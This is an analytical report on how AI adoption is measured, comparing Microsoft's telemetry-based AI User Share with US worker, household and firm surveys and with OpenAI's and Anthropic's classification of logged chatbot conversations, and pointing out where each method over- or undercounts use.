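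Some reports of the release contain mistakes. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the Emirates' first-quarter figure, 70.1%, as the new one, while both RYT9 and the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) give 73.3%. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes the measure as how many people use AI daily, although a single visit is enough to be counted. Its headline is also misleading, because the American share rose by 1.7 points, more than the world's, and only the country's ranking stalled, at 21st.

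The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, yet about 20 countries have higher rates of use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the highest rates to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. That is plausible, but the ranking alone can't confirm it, and Microsoft's method may overstate use in some of the top countries. For example, the United Arab Emirates has many migrant labourers, many of whom presumably own a phone but no computer. The method assumes that they use AI as much as the country's Windows users, who are more likely to work in offices.

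Small differences in rank mean very little. Norway fell from third place to fifth between the first and second quarters of 2026 even though its share rose, and it is now only half a percentage point from Ireland. Different blending weights or phone ratios could easily reorder countries this close together.

South Korea has climbed fastest among the large economies, from 25th place to 12th in a year. 조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*, reports that its AI User Share first exceeded 40% in June 2026, and that Microsoft found it had the largest gains of any major economy for three quarters in a row. Twelve of the fifteen economies that grew fastest between June 2025 and March 2026 are in Asia. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to AI models' better performance in local languages. In Japanese, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% on a standard knowledge test and GPT-4o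 scored 80%. Japan's AI User Share grew by a third in the nine months to March.

The language explanation fits Japan and South Korea well, but Microsoft's evidence for it elsewhere is limited. The test it relies on covers 14 languages, including the main languages of only two of the seven fastest-growing economies (South Korea, Thailand, Japan, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey), namely South Korea and Japan. Models may well have improved in Thai and Turkish too, but they also improved in most other ways over the same months, and the telemetry can't separate these causes of growth.

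### Income, internet access and AI use

Richer countries tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and AI User Share, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both measures. But Jordan, with a GDP per person of about $4,500, had a higher share (25.4%) than Kuwait (17.7%), where GDP per person was about $34,000.

Part of the correlation follows from the formula. For example, a rich country and a poor one might have device factors of 1 and 0.2, with 25% of Windows users visiting AI services in both. If phone traffic equals desktop traffic in each country, Microsoft's method gives the rich one an AI User Share of about 44% and the poor one about 10%. Some of this difference would be real, because people without a device can't use AI. But many people in poor countries go online only by phone, and Microsoft infers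 their AI use from the few who have computers. Higher phone traffic in poor countries partly offsets this, but Microsoft replaces a country's phone ratio with the regional average if it is more than 1.8 times that average.

In the 2025 data, most rich countries had shares between 25% and 45%, and Misra and colleagues suggested that use might be approaching a ceiling under conditions at the time. A year later, Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%, so any ceiling was higher than it had appeared in 2025.

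Misra and colleagues also divided each country's share by the proportion of its people who have internet access. In Zambia, AI users made up 12% of working-age people but 34% of those online, and in Pakistan the figures were 10% and 33%. Among countries with their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access averaged 23% of those online, compared with 20% in the other countries. The researchers concluded that poor countries lack access more than they lack demand.

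This result could reflect who is online. Where a third of the population has internet access, that third is likely to be younger, better educated and more urban than the rest, and such people use AI more everywhere. Connecting the other two-thirds would probably add users at a lower rate, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing by the share of people online also magnifies any error in the original estimate. Burundi has no estimate of its own, and dividing its regional average of 6% by its very low rate of internet access suggests that 55% of Burundians online use AI, a higher share than in France. The researchers left such countries out of their comparison, but the full list includes them.

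In 2024 the World Bank published estimates based on web traffic, as Misra and colleagues describe. Its researchers took the number of visits to ChatGPT's website from the analytics company Semrush and divided it by the number of internet users in each country. Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. Because one person can make many visits, a few enthusiasts can produce a very high figure in a tiny country. Traffic per internet user also leaves out the roughly one-third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access. The World Bank's method measures a mixture of how many people use AI and how often they use it, while Microsoft's measures only how many people use it. Singapore, the United States and Canada ranked high on both.

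### The gap between North and South

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of wealthy industrial countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, and a Global South that includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The gap in AI use between them, measured in percentage points, has widened in every period.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
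| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The ratio has barely changed. It fell slightly in the second quarter of 2026, but rounding the shares to one decimal place could account for the difference. When two shares grow by the same proportion, the gap between them in percentage points widens. If both shares doubled, for example, the gap would double to 25 points and the ratio would stay at 1.78.

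Microsoft described adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in the first quarter. This is correct in percentage points, since adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

Most AI users nevertheless live in the South. The world share of 18.8% is much closer to the South's figure than to the North's, which implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. Although a smaller share of them use AI, those who do make up about two-thirds of the world's users, or nearly 700 million people. By the same arithmetic, about 70% of the people who took up AI in the second quarter of 2026 live in the South.

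OpenAI's data give a different impression of the trend. They show that ChatGPT's weekly users had grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. But OpenAI's charts show each region's users as a multiple of their number in July 2023, so a region that started with few users can show fast growth while adding relatively few people. For example, a region that went from 2 million users to 20 million would have grown tenfold, while one that went from 40 million to 160 million would have grown fourfold but added nearly seven times as many people.

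Because the South started from a lower base, its share could grow faster in proportion while the gap in percentage points widened. But Microsoft's figures don't show this faster growth. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the South's share rose by 24% and the North's by 26%. These figures may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI's comparison starts two years earlier, when ChatGPT was still new in many poor countries. Populations also grow faster in the South, which raises the number of users more than the share. A third possibility is that people in Africa and Asia are taking up ChatGPT on phones, where OpenAI counts them and Microsoft can't observe them.

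Internet access accounts for a large part of the gap in AI use between North and South. In Microsoft's first-quarter figures, 90.1% of people in the North were online and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share online shows that about 31% of people online use AI in the North and 23% in the South, which cuts the North-to-South ratio from 1.79 to 1.30. Digital skills, language and income may explain much of the remaining gap.

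Microsoft warns that the benefits of AI will stay unevenly spread until the Global South has better electricity, internet connections and skills. This warning infers benefits from use, but the AI User Share is no better evidence of benefits than a count of ChatGPT's users. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* distinguishes use from benefit, since some countries where people can use AI are much better placed than others to get higher output, more work or improved public services from it. A gap in use could therefore understate the gap in benefits, or overstate it if each use is worth more in poorer countries.

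### Whether the world total is too low

Roughly 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, according to the World Bank, so a share of 18.8% is about one billion users. Microsoft's blog post *Global AI adoption in 2025* described the earlier figure of 16.3% as one in six people worldwide, but that figure also covers only working-age people. One in six of them is under 900 million, while one in six of everybody would be more than 1.3 billion.

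The estimate of one billion users covers all 19 services, but OpenAI's July count for ChatGPT alone is about as large. The mismatch is bigger when China is excluded, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. Misra and colleagues put the number of AI users in China at over 195 million in 2025, which leaves about 800 million in the rest of the world, or fewer if Chinese use has grown since.

Several weaknesses in Microsoft's method can't explain this mismatch. Leaving out people with under 90 minutes of activity raises the estimate, and so does assuming that phone and desktop use are independent, so correcting either would make the total smaller and the mismatch worse. Better data for China, Russia and Iran would probably raise the world total, but OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in any of the three, so the extra people would mostly be users of other services.

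Differences in who is counted can explain part of the gap. Microsoft's total leaves out people under 15 and over 64, some of whom use ChatGPT. In choosing that age range, Misra and colleagues cited a Pew Research Center survey in which only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT, but the survey dates from early 2024. OpenAI's count also includes some people more than once. At an average of 1.1 counted identities per person, one billion users are about 910 million people. If one in ten of those people is outside Microsoft's age range, about 820 million remain, close to Microsoft's 800 million.

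These allowances cover little besides ChatGPT. They leave out people outside China who use only Gemini, Meta AI or another chatbot, and Gemini alone had about 950 million monthly users in July. They also leave out people who used ChatGPT during the month but not in the week that OpenAI counted. Microsoft's definition refers to use during the reported period and its charts show three-month averages, so its window is longer than a week and its total should be the larger of the two.

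Microsoft's world total is probably too low, most likely because it undercounts phone use. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's mobile app alone has one billion monthly users, as many as Microsoft estimates for all AI services on all devices. A much larger share of AI use may happen on phones than general web browsing suggests, especially in countries where few people own a computer. Misra and colleagues suggest improving the measure with mobile app data from firms such as Sensor Tower.

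Adding the 910 million people behind ChatGPT's weekly count to the 195 million in China gives a rough minimum of about 1.1 billion people of all ages in July 2026. This excludes people elsewhere who use only other chatbots. ChatGPT's weekly count had grown by another 200 million by the end of September.

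## Surveys of workers, households and firms

Surveys can count AI use that Microsoft's telemetry misses, because they ask people about their use on any device. The United States is a good place to compare the two methods, since several organisations survey it regularly. Their latest surveys put US adoption at anywhere from about 20% to 78%, while Microsoft estimates 33%. Most of the spread comes from differences in who answers and what counts as use, but Microsoft's figure still looks too low.

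### Five surveys of one country

The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, has included questions about generative AI since August 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) describes the questions. The survey gives respondents a short definition, with ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples, then asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A second question covers use outside the job, and anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user. By this measure, 54.5% of working-age adults used generative AI in August 2025 and 61.8% in May 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database. FRED also lists a rate of 54.8% for use outside work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say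 they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs in May.

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI of any kind in their role. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% said they used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

Pew Research Center, another American polling organisation, asks adults of all ages about named products. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT use at 44% in February 2026, up from 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. The 2026 figure was 61% among adults under 30 and 19% among those aged 65 and over. Until 2025 Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 it asked about several chatbots together, so the rise from 2025 to 2026 is less certain than the earlier ones.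 *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives Pew's figure for use of any chatbot as 49%, up from 33% in 2024.

The Census Bureau surveys firms through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks it asks part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a usage rate of 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026.

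The Atlanta Fed also surveys firms, but it questions senior executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes the November 2025 round, in which 1,032 executives marked which of seven technologies their firms used. The list included robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation with language models. Firms that used at least one of the seven employed 78% of workers, and firms that used language models employed 54%.

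| Source | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI, at work or outside it | 61.8% (May 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | 45.2% (May 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees aged 18 and over | Any AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% (August 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | All adults | ChatGPT | 44% (February 2026) |
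| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 19.8% (May 2026) |
| Allen, from the Atlanta Fed | Executives, weighted by employees | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% (November 2025) |
| Microsoft | Computers, extrapolated to people aged 15–64 | A visit to one of 19 AI services | 33.0% (second quarter of 2026) |

### Firms and the people in them

The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers who do, even when every survey answer is accurate. For example, an economy might have 100 firms, of which 95 have four employees each and use no AI. The other five have 200 employees each and have bought a chatbot that half of their staff use. In this economy, 5% of firms use AI, but 72% of workers (1,000 of 1,380) have an employer that does, and 36% use it themselves.

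The American economy shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. According to Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. In the Census survey, 37% of these large firms used AI, nearly twice the national rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%. Shares of firms and shares of workers are easy to confuse. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but a few lines later it describes this as "49% of U.S. organizations", which is more than double the Census rate.

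Allen thinks the executive survey reports more AI use than the Census survey probably in large part because it includes a larger share of big firms. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises their figure only to 32%, so about 46 points of the gap to the executive survey's 78% must have other causes. The executive survey listed seven named technologies, which probably helps people remember what they use better than one general question does. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. If so, the executives' figures are too high by an unknown amount.

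### The Census Bureau changes its question

From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to capture substantial use, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements and sort invoices would correctly have answered no. The Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported one of the first results. EIG, an American think tank, reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

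In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the rate rose to 17.3%. Allen calculates that the old measure had grown by 3.9 points over the previous year, so two months of real growth would explain less than one of the seven extra points, and the new wording produced the rest. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points) but by 47% in professional services (10.6 points). Manufacturers presumably use AI mostly in their offices, which the old question left out, whereas it already covered a consultancy's use of AI to write reports, because reports are its product.

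Nearly half of the 16-point rise in measured adoption, from 3.8% in 2023 to 19.8% in May 2026, comes from the new survey question, so adoption grew less than fivefold.

European data suggest that the new question may still miss much of firms' AI use. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries on whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Of the EU firms that use AI, 21% use it in production and 35% in marketing and sales. The share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applies this relationship to the American production rate of about 7% in early 2025 and predicts that 34% of firms used AI for any purpose. For October 2025, when the production rate was 10%, it predicts 45%, compared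 with the 17% found using the new question.

The St. Louis Fed's economists attribute much of the shortfall to the question's format, since firms answer yes more often when they see a list of specific technologies. Two special Census questionnaires with longer lists found higher rates. The European ratio also may not apply to American firms. Either way, the low early Census figures were poor evidence that AI was spreading slowly through business, though several papers used them that way.

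### What respondents know, notice and admit

Surveys of firms and workers still give different figures under the new wording. In November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but firms that reported using any AI employed only about 32% of workers. If both figures were right, at least 9% of workers would be using AI at firms that reported using none.

One obvious explanation is that some employees use AI without telling their employer. Allen cites 2023 and 2024 surveys, by the Conference Board and by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which a notable amount of workplace use happened without managers' knowledge or approval. Something similar happened in the early 2010s, when office workers opened their own accounts with the storage service Box and brought it into their companies.

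Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because the executives reported such high adoption. That argument relies on the survey whose respondents had the strongest reason to overstate. A better reason for doubt is that hidden use makes a firm's answer wrong only if the person answering knows of no AI use at all, which is unlikely in a company with thousands of staff. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of employees used AI in the second quarter of 2026, while 47% said their organisation had integrated it. At least 5% of employees therefore used AI in a workplace that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. Some were hiding it, and others may have been using a free chatbot that nobody had forbidden.

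Surveys are also limited by what respondents know. One in five employees in Kemp's data did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI, and 10% to 11% of firms in the Census survey did not know whether they used it. People can also use AI without recognising it, for instance when an email program suggests a reply. In late 2024, 14% of Bick and colleagues' respondents reported using generative AI inside other software such as Microsoft Copilot, half as many as reported using ChatGPT. These figures leave out people who used such features without knowing it, and a survey cannot easily count them.

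Bick and colleagues found a different kind of undercount in their own survey. They had always begun by asking whether respondents had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the remaining questions on it. In August 2025 they randomly assigned respondents to either this order or one that first asked whether they used it. The measured share who had heard of generative AI was 79.6% with the old order and 88.4% with the new one. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people denied having heard of it to get fewer questions. Panel members receive about $1.65 to $2.75 per completed survey, so a shorter survey pays more per minute.

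Among people who had heard of generative AI, about the same share used it in both groups, so the old order had left out both users and non-users. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives the original estimate for August 2024 as 39.4%. Multiplying that by 88.4 ÷ 79.6 gives about 44%, and the corrected figure in FRED is 44.6%.

The paid online panel used by Bick and colleagues doesn't seem to have exaggerated use, even though people who answer internet surveys for money are probably more at ease with technology than average. Bick and colleagues checked their results against a Pew survey that sampled postal addresses at random and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT in February 2024, and Bick and colleagues found 29% that autumn. The later date alone should have produced a larger difference, since Pew's rate for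 all adults rose by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025.

Gallup, which recruits its panel at random, provides a second check on the online survey once the definitions match. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults in the online survey had used generative AI for work in the previous week, including those who used it only once, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If the split between daily, occasional and one-day users is the same as in earlier rounds, about 28% of employed adults used it on more than one day. Gallup's figure for use a few times a week or more was 30%.

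### Why Microsoft's 33% is lower

Microsoft estimates that 33.0% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, while a survey by Bick and colleagues found that 61.8% of those aged 18 to 64 used it in the same quarter. The difference in age range can hardly matter, but the services covered differ more. Microsoft counts visits to 19 AI sites, while a survey respondent can also count an image generator or an assistant inside a word processor.

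The period a survey asks about also affects its estimate. Bick and colleagues set no time limit when they ask whether people use generative AI, so someone who last used a chatbot months ago can answer yes. In 2024, about 18% of their users had not used it in the previous week. If that share is unchanged, roughly 50% of working-age adults now use it in any given week, which is still 17 points above an estimate that covers a longer period.

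Pew's data point the same way. Weighted by the size of each age group, its rates imply that about half of adults under 65 have used ChatGPT, one of the 19 services Microsoft counts. Some of them may have tried it only once, but a third would have to have stopped using it to bring the figure down to 33%. Microsoft infers phone use from general web traffic, and the American surveys are consistent with the suspicion that its estimate is too low.

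Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) also shows how much the chatbots' users overlap. It reports that 44% of U.S. adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These rates add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has used more than two. Only about 5% of adults use a chatbot but not ChatGPT, so adding them to a count of ChatGPT's U.S. users would raise it by about a ninth.

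Surveys are a weaker check on Microsoft's figures outside the United States. The St. Louis Fed's economists found that worker surveys put the United States ahead of Europe, while firm surveys had put Europe ahead because the American survey used a narrow question. An online panel can represent working-age Americans because about 97% of them live in a household with internet access, but this cheap method doesn't work in poorer countries, where fewer people are online. On Microsoft's figures for Pakistan, a perfectly accurate survey of internet users would report a usage rate of 33% when the rate for the whole working-age population was 10%. Avoiding this error requires home visits or other offline methods, which cost more and take longer, so the countries where Microsoft's assumptions matter most are also the hardest to survey.

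### How often and for how long

In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it every workday. Of the people who used it for work in late 2024, 21% told Bick and colleagues that they spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it, 47% said between 15 minutes and an hour, and 32% said an hour or more.

Multiplying days of use by minutes of use per day gives the share of all working hours in which people use generative AI. The FRED Blog puts it at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024. That is about five and a half hours a week for each of the 45.2% of workers who use it, assuming a 40-hour week. The estimate is rough, because people remember minutes poorly and answer in broad bands. For late 2024, the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives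 a range of 1% to 7%. Respondents think they save less time than they spend using AI, 2.2% of working hours.

Use also extends to most occupations, but few have very high rates of use. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but in only one out of six do more than 70%. No single task has a usage rate above 70%. Two people with the same job title often differ in whether they use AI, so an occupation's average is a poor guide to whether a particular worker does. The survey also found that people who use it for one task tend to take it up for others, which suggests that use may deepen as they gain experience.

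Polls differ on how fast heavy use is growing. In polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos, the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Gallup's figure for the share of employees using AI daily rose only from 15% to 16% between the second quarter and August. Use outside work, which Gallup leaves out, could account for some of the difference. Gallup's own studies also differ. In one that it ran with two non-profit organisations, 28% of employees used AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*), while in Gallup's own tracker 32% used it at least a few times a week. The weekly figure should have been higher, because it also includes people who use AI only once a week, unless many of the answers were collected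 earlier.

### The computer and the internet

Bick and colleagues copied their main question from a government survey that asked Americans about computers between 1984 and 2003, so that they could compare generative AI with computers. They count the years from each technology's first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC of August 1981 for the personal computer, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI.

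Measured this way, generative AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did. About 20% of working-age adults used a computer after three years. Internet use reached 20% after two years and 60% after seven. Generative AI use was 39% after two years, or 45% with the corrected question order, and had passed 60% by May 2026, after three and a half years.

In 2024 about 27% of workers used generative AI at work, slightly more than the 25% who used a computer at work in 1984. The researchers initially described workplace adoption of the two as equally fast, but the published version of the paper, with corrected figures, describes generative AI adoption as faster. The early difference was much larger outside work, where 34% used generative AI and 5% had used computers.

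The starting dates are open to dispute, and Bick and colleagues mention that they chose them partly from ChatGPT's answers. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then would make 1984 the seventh year of the personal computer and leave it further behind generative AI. But generative AI's start could also be moved back, to 2020, when OpenAI began to offer other companies access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Generative AI would then have taken about six years to pass 60%, close to the internet's seven. Moving the internet's start back to 1991, when the World Wide Web became public, would restore most of generative AI's lead. All of these technologies existed for years before ordinary people found them easy to use, and counting from the breakthrough product leaves those years out.

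Cost complicates the comparison more than dates do. A household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in 1997 needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that most Americans already owned. So, as Bick and colleagues point out, similar adoption rates at work don't necessarily mean similar benefits.

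## What logged conversations show

Surveys depend on what people remember of their chatbot use, but the companies that run chatbots have records of the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, use AI models to sort samples of these conversations into categories and publish the totals. These totals show what people ask for in more detail than a survey can, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers helped.

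### How OpenAI sorts messages

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They drew the conversations at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, leaving out company accounts and anyone who gave an age under 18. To protect privacy, no person read the messages. Software removed names and other identifying details, and one of OpenAI's models then answered a fixed set of questions about each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

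One of the model's tasks was to label whether a message was likely to be part of a job. In the instructions, the example of a work message is a request to rewrite an HR complaint, and the example of a non-work message is a question about whether ice reduces pimples. The model had no information about the user's occupation. If a nurse asked whether two medicines could be taken together, the label would be a guess about whether she was asking for a patient or for her mother.

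The researchers checked the model against human labels on only 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement is measured by kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Human labellers' agreement beyond chance, measured by κ, was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and only 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. If two labellers would pick the same topic 20% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.46 means they agreed about 57% of the time. If they would agree on quality half the time by chance, a κ of 0.13 also means about 57% agreement, which is barely better than chance. A model can't closely match labellers who disagree this often, so the topic shares are approximate and the quality measure means very little.

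The test conversations also came from a different population, users of another chatbot who agreed to share their exchanges in a public collection called WildChat. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that Washington Post journalists classed 21% of 458 WildChat queries as creative writing and role-play. In the ChatGPT study, games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages. A classifier's error rate on WildChat may therefore not hold for the messages in that study.

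The Thoughtful Technologist blog tested the published instructions on invented examples. When a conversation was entirely about work but ended with a casual message, the model classified that last message as unrelated to work. Errors like this affect the size of the work share more than its trend, because the researchers used the same instructions for every month. The errors would create a false trend only if they became more common over time.

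OpenAI has continued the measurements in its Signals data, with the same classifiers but a different sampling method. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals draws 100,000 messages a month directly, whereas the 2025 study drew conversations and then picked a message from each. This can change the results. If 90 people each have a two-message chat about dinner and ten people each have a 50-message chat about a work report, picking one message per conversation gives a work share of 10%, while drawing from all the messages gives 74%. Real conversations differ less than this, and OpenAI reports only "some variations" between the two sets of results.

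Signals also leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. People who handle confidential material at work are presumably more likely to refuse, which would lower the measured share of work-related use.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Work messages grew 3.4 times over that year, while other messages grew eight times. About two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time, rather than from newcomers with different interests.

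Workers who moved to company accounts or coding tools left the sample. This must explain some of the fall in the work share, but probably not much. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025, of which roughly 730 million were for work. For the work share to have stayed at 47%, people would have had to send another 930 million work messages a day on company accounts. Even the 9 million business users OpenAI reported in February 2026 would each have had to send about 100 a day.

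Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share kept falling steadily through December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that the balance between work and personal use in the first quarter followed past trends. A falling work share does not imply falling benefits. Chatterji and colleagues argue that AI's effect on unpaid activity at home may be at least as large as its effect on paid work. Someone who plans a week's meals in five minutes instead of thirty saves 25 minutes, but national accounts don't record that gain.

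Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans, accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and information seeking for 21.3%. Tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of all messages. Programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. According to United Nations University, about two-thirds of writing requests are for ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user already has.

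These shares change as the product changes. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, writing fell from 34% of messages to 24%, and technical help fell from nearly 12% to 5%. By the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a new image generator, 7.8% of messages involved making or analysing images and other media, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting a finished output such as an email or code, and "expressing" is everything else, such as small talk. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Among work-related messages, doing made up 56%. The boundary between asking and doing depends heavily on phrasing. The Thoughtful Technologist found that a question about how to make an email look more professional counted as asking,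 although the user presumably wanted a better email.

The main evidence in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* is that people are more than twice as likely to request an output ("doing") at work as elsewhere. During the year to mid-2025, overall use went from an even split between asking and doing to a clear lead for asking, the opposite of the change the title suggests.

### Who sends the messages

Young adults send far more than their share of messages. The Harvard Gazette reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in the 2025 study. Older people have since been catching up. In France and Czechia, the share sent by people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. These figures cover only users who told OpenAI their age, and some may have lied about it.

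In 2025, people with typically feminine names became a slight majority of users whose names OpenAI could classify, and they remained the majority in 2026. OpenAI found that their lead was largest in countries including Brazil and Poland, while men's names dominated most in countries including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. OpenAI classifies a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender, which probably excludes names like Andrea, a man's name in Italy and a woman's in most other places. The results are useful for tracking large changes, such as the near disappearance of the early male majority, but not for detecting differences of one or two points.

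To study education and occupation, the researchers matched users to employment records inside a data clean room, a secure system that released only totals for groups of at least 100 users. Educated people in highly paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, which fits the surveys. But the matching could cover only people with employment records, who probably include few informal workers.

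### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, uses the same basic method, with Claude as the classifier. Claude matches each work conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation, and assigns the conversation to the occupation whose workers usually do that task. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different tasks in conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common, mostly coding-related, accounted for 24% of the conversations.

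Occupation figures from logged conversations describe the task, not the user's job, so when a florist asks Claude to fix her website, the conversation counts as web developers' work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared a survey of about 9,700 Claude users with their logs. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI staff, found that 16.8% of work messages concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's. Among messages specific to any occupation, the figure was 43.5%. The Economic Index is therefore better evidence that Claude does a lot of programmers' tasks than that programmers use Claude a lot, although both are probably true.

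Anthropic (2025) also compares countries by use per working-age person. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 2% of that population and 6% of the use scores 3. As with the World Bank's traffic measure, a few heavy users can produce a high score. PPC Land reports that the top 20 countries had 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier. If use per person were equal across 120 countries, the top 20 would have 17%.

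OpenAI, by contrast, reported in August that the gap between countries was closing for ChatGPT. Part of its evidence is that countries such as Peru and Costa Rica rose in a ranking by messages per person. A ranking can't show that the gap is closing, because whenever one country rises another has to fall. Suppose a poorer country goes from 20 messages per person to 25 and overtakes a neighbour, while the leading country goes from 100 to 130. The leader's use per person has gone from 5 to 5.2 times the poorer country's, so the gap between them has widened.

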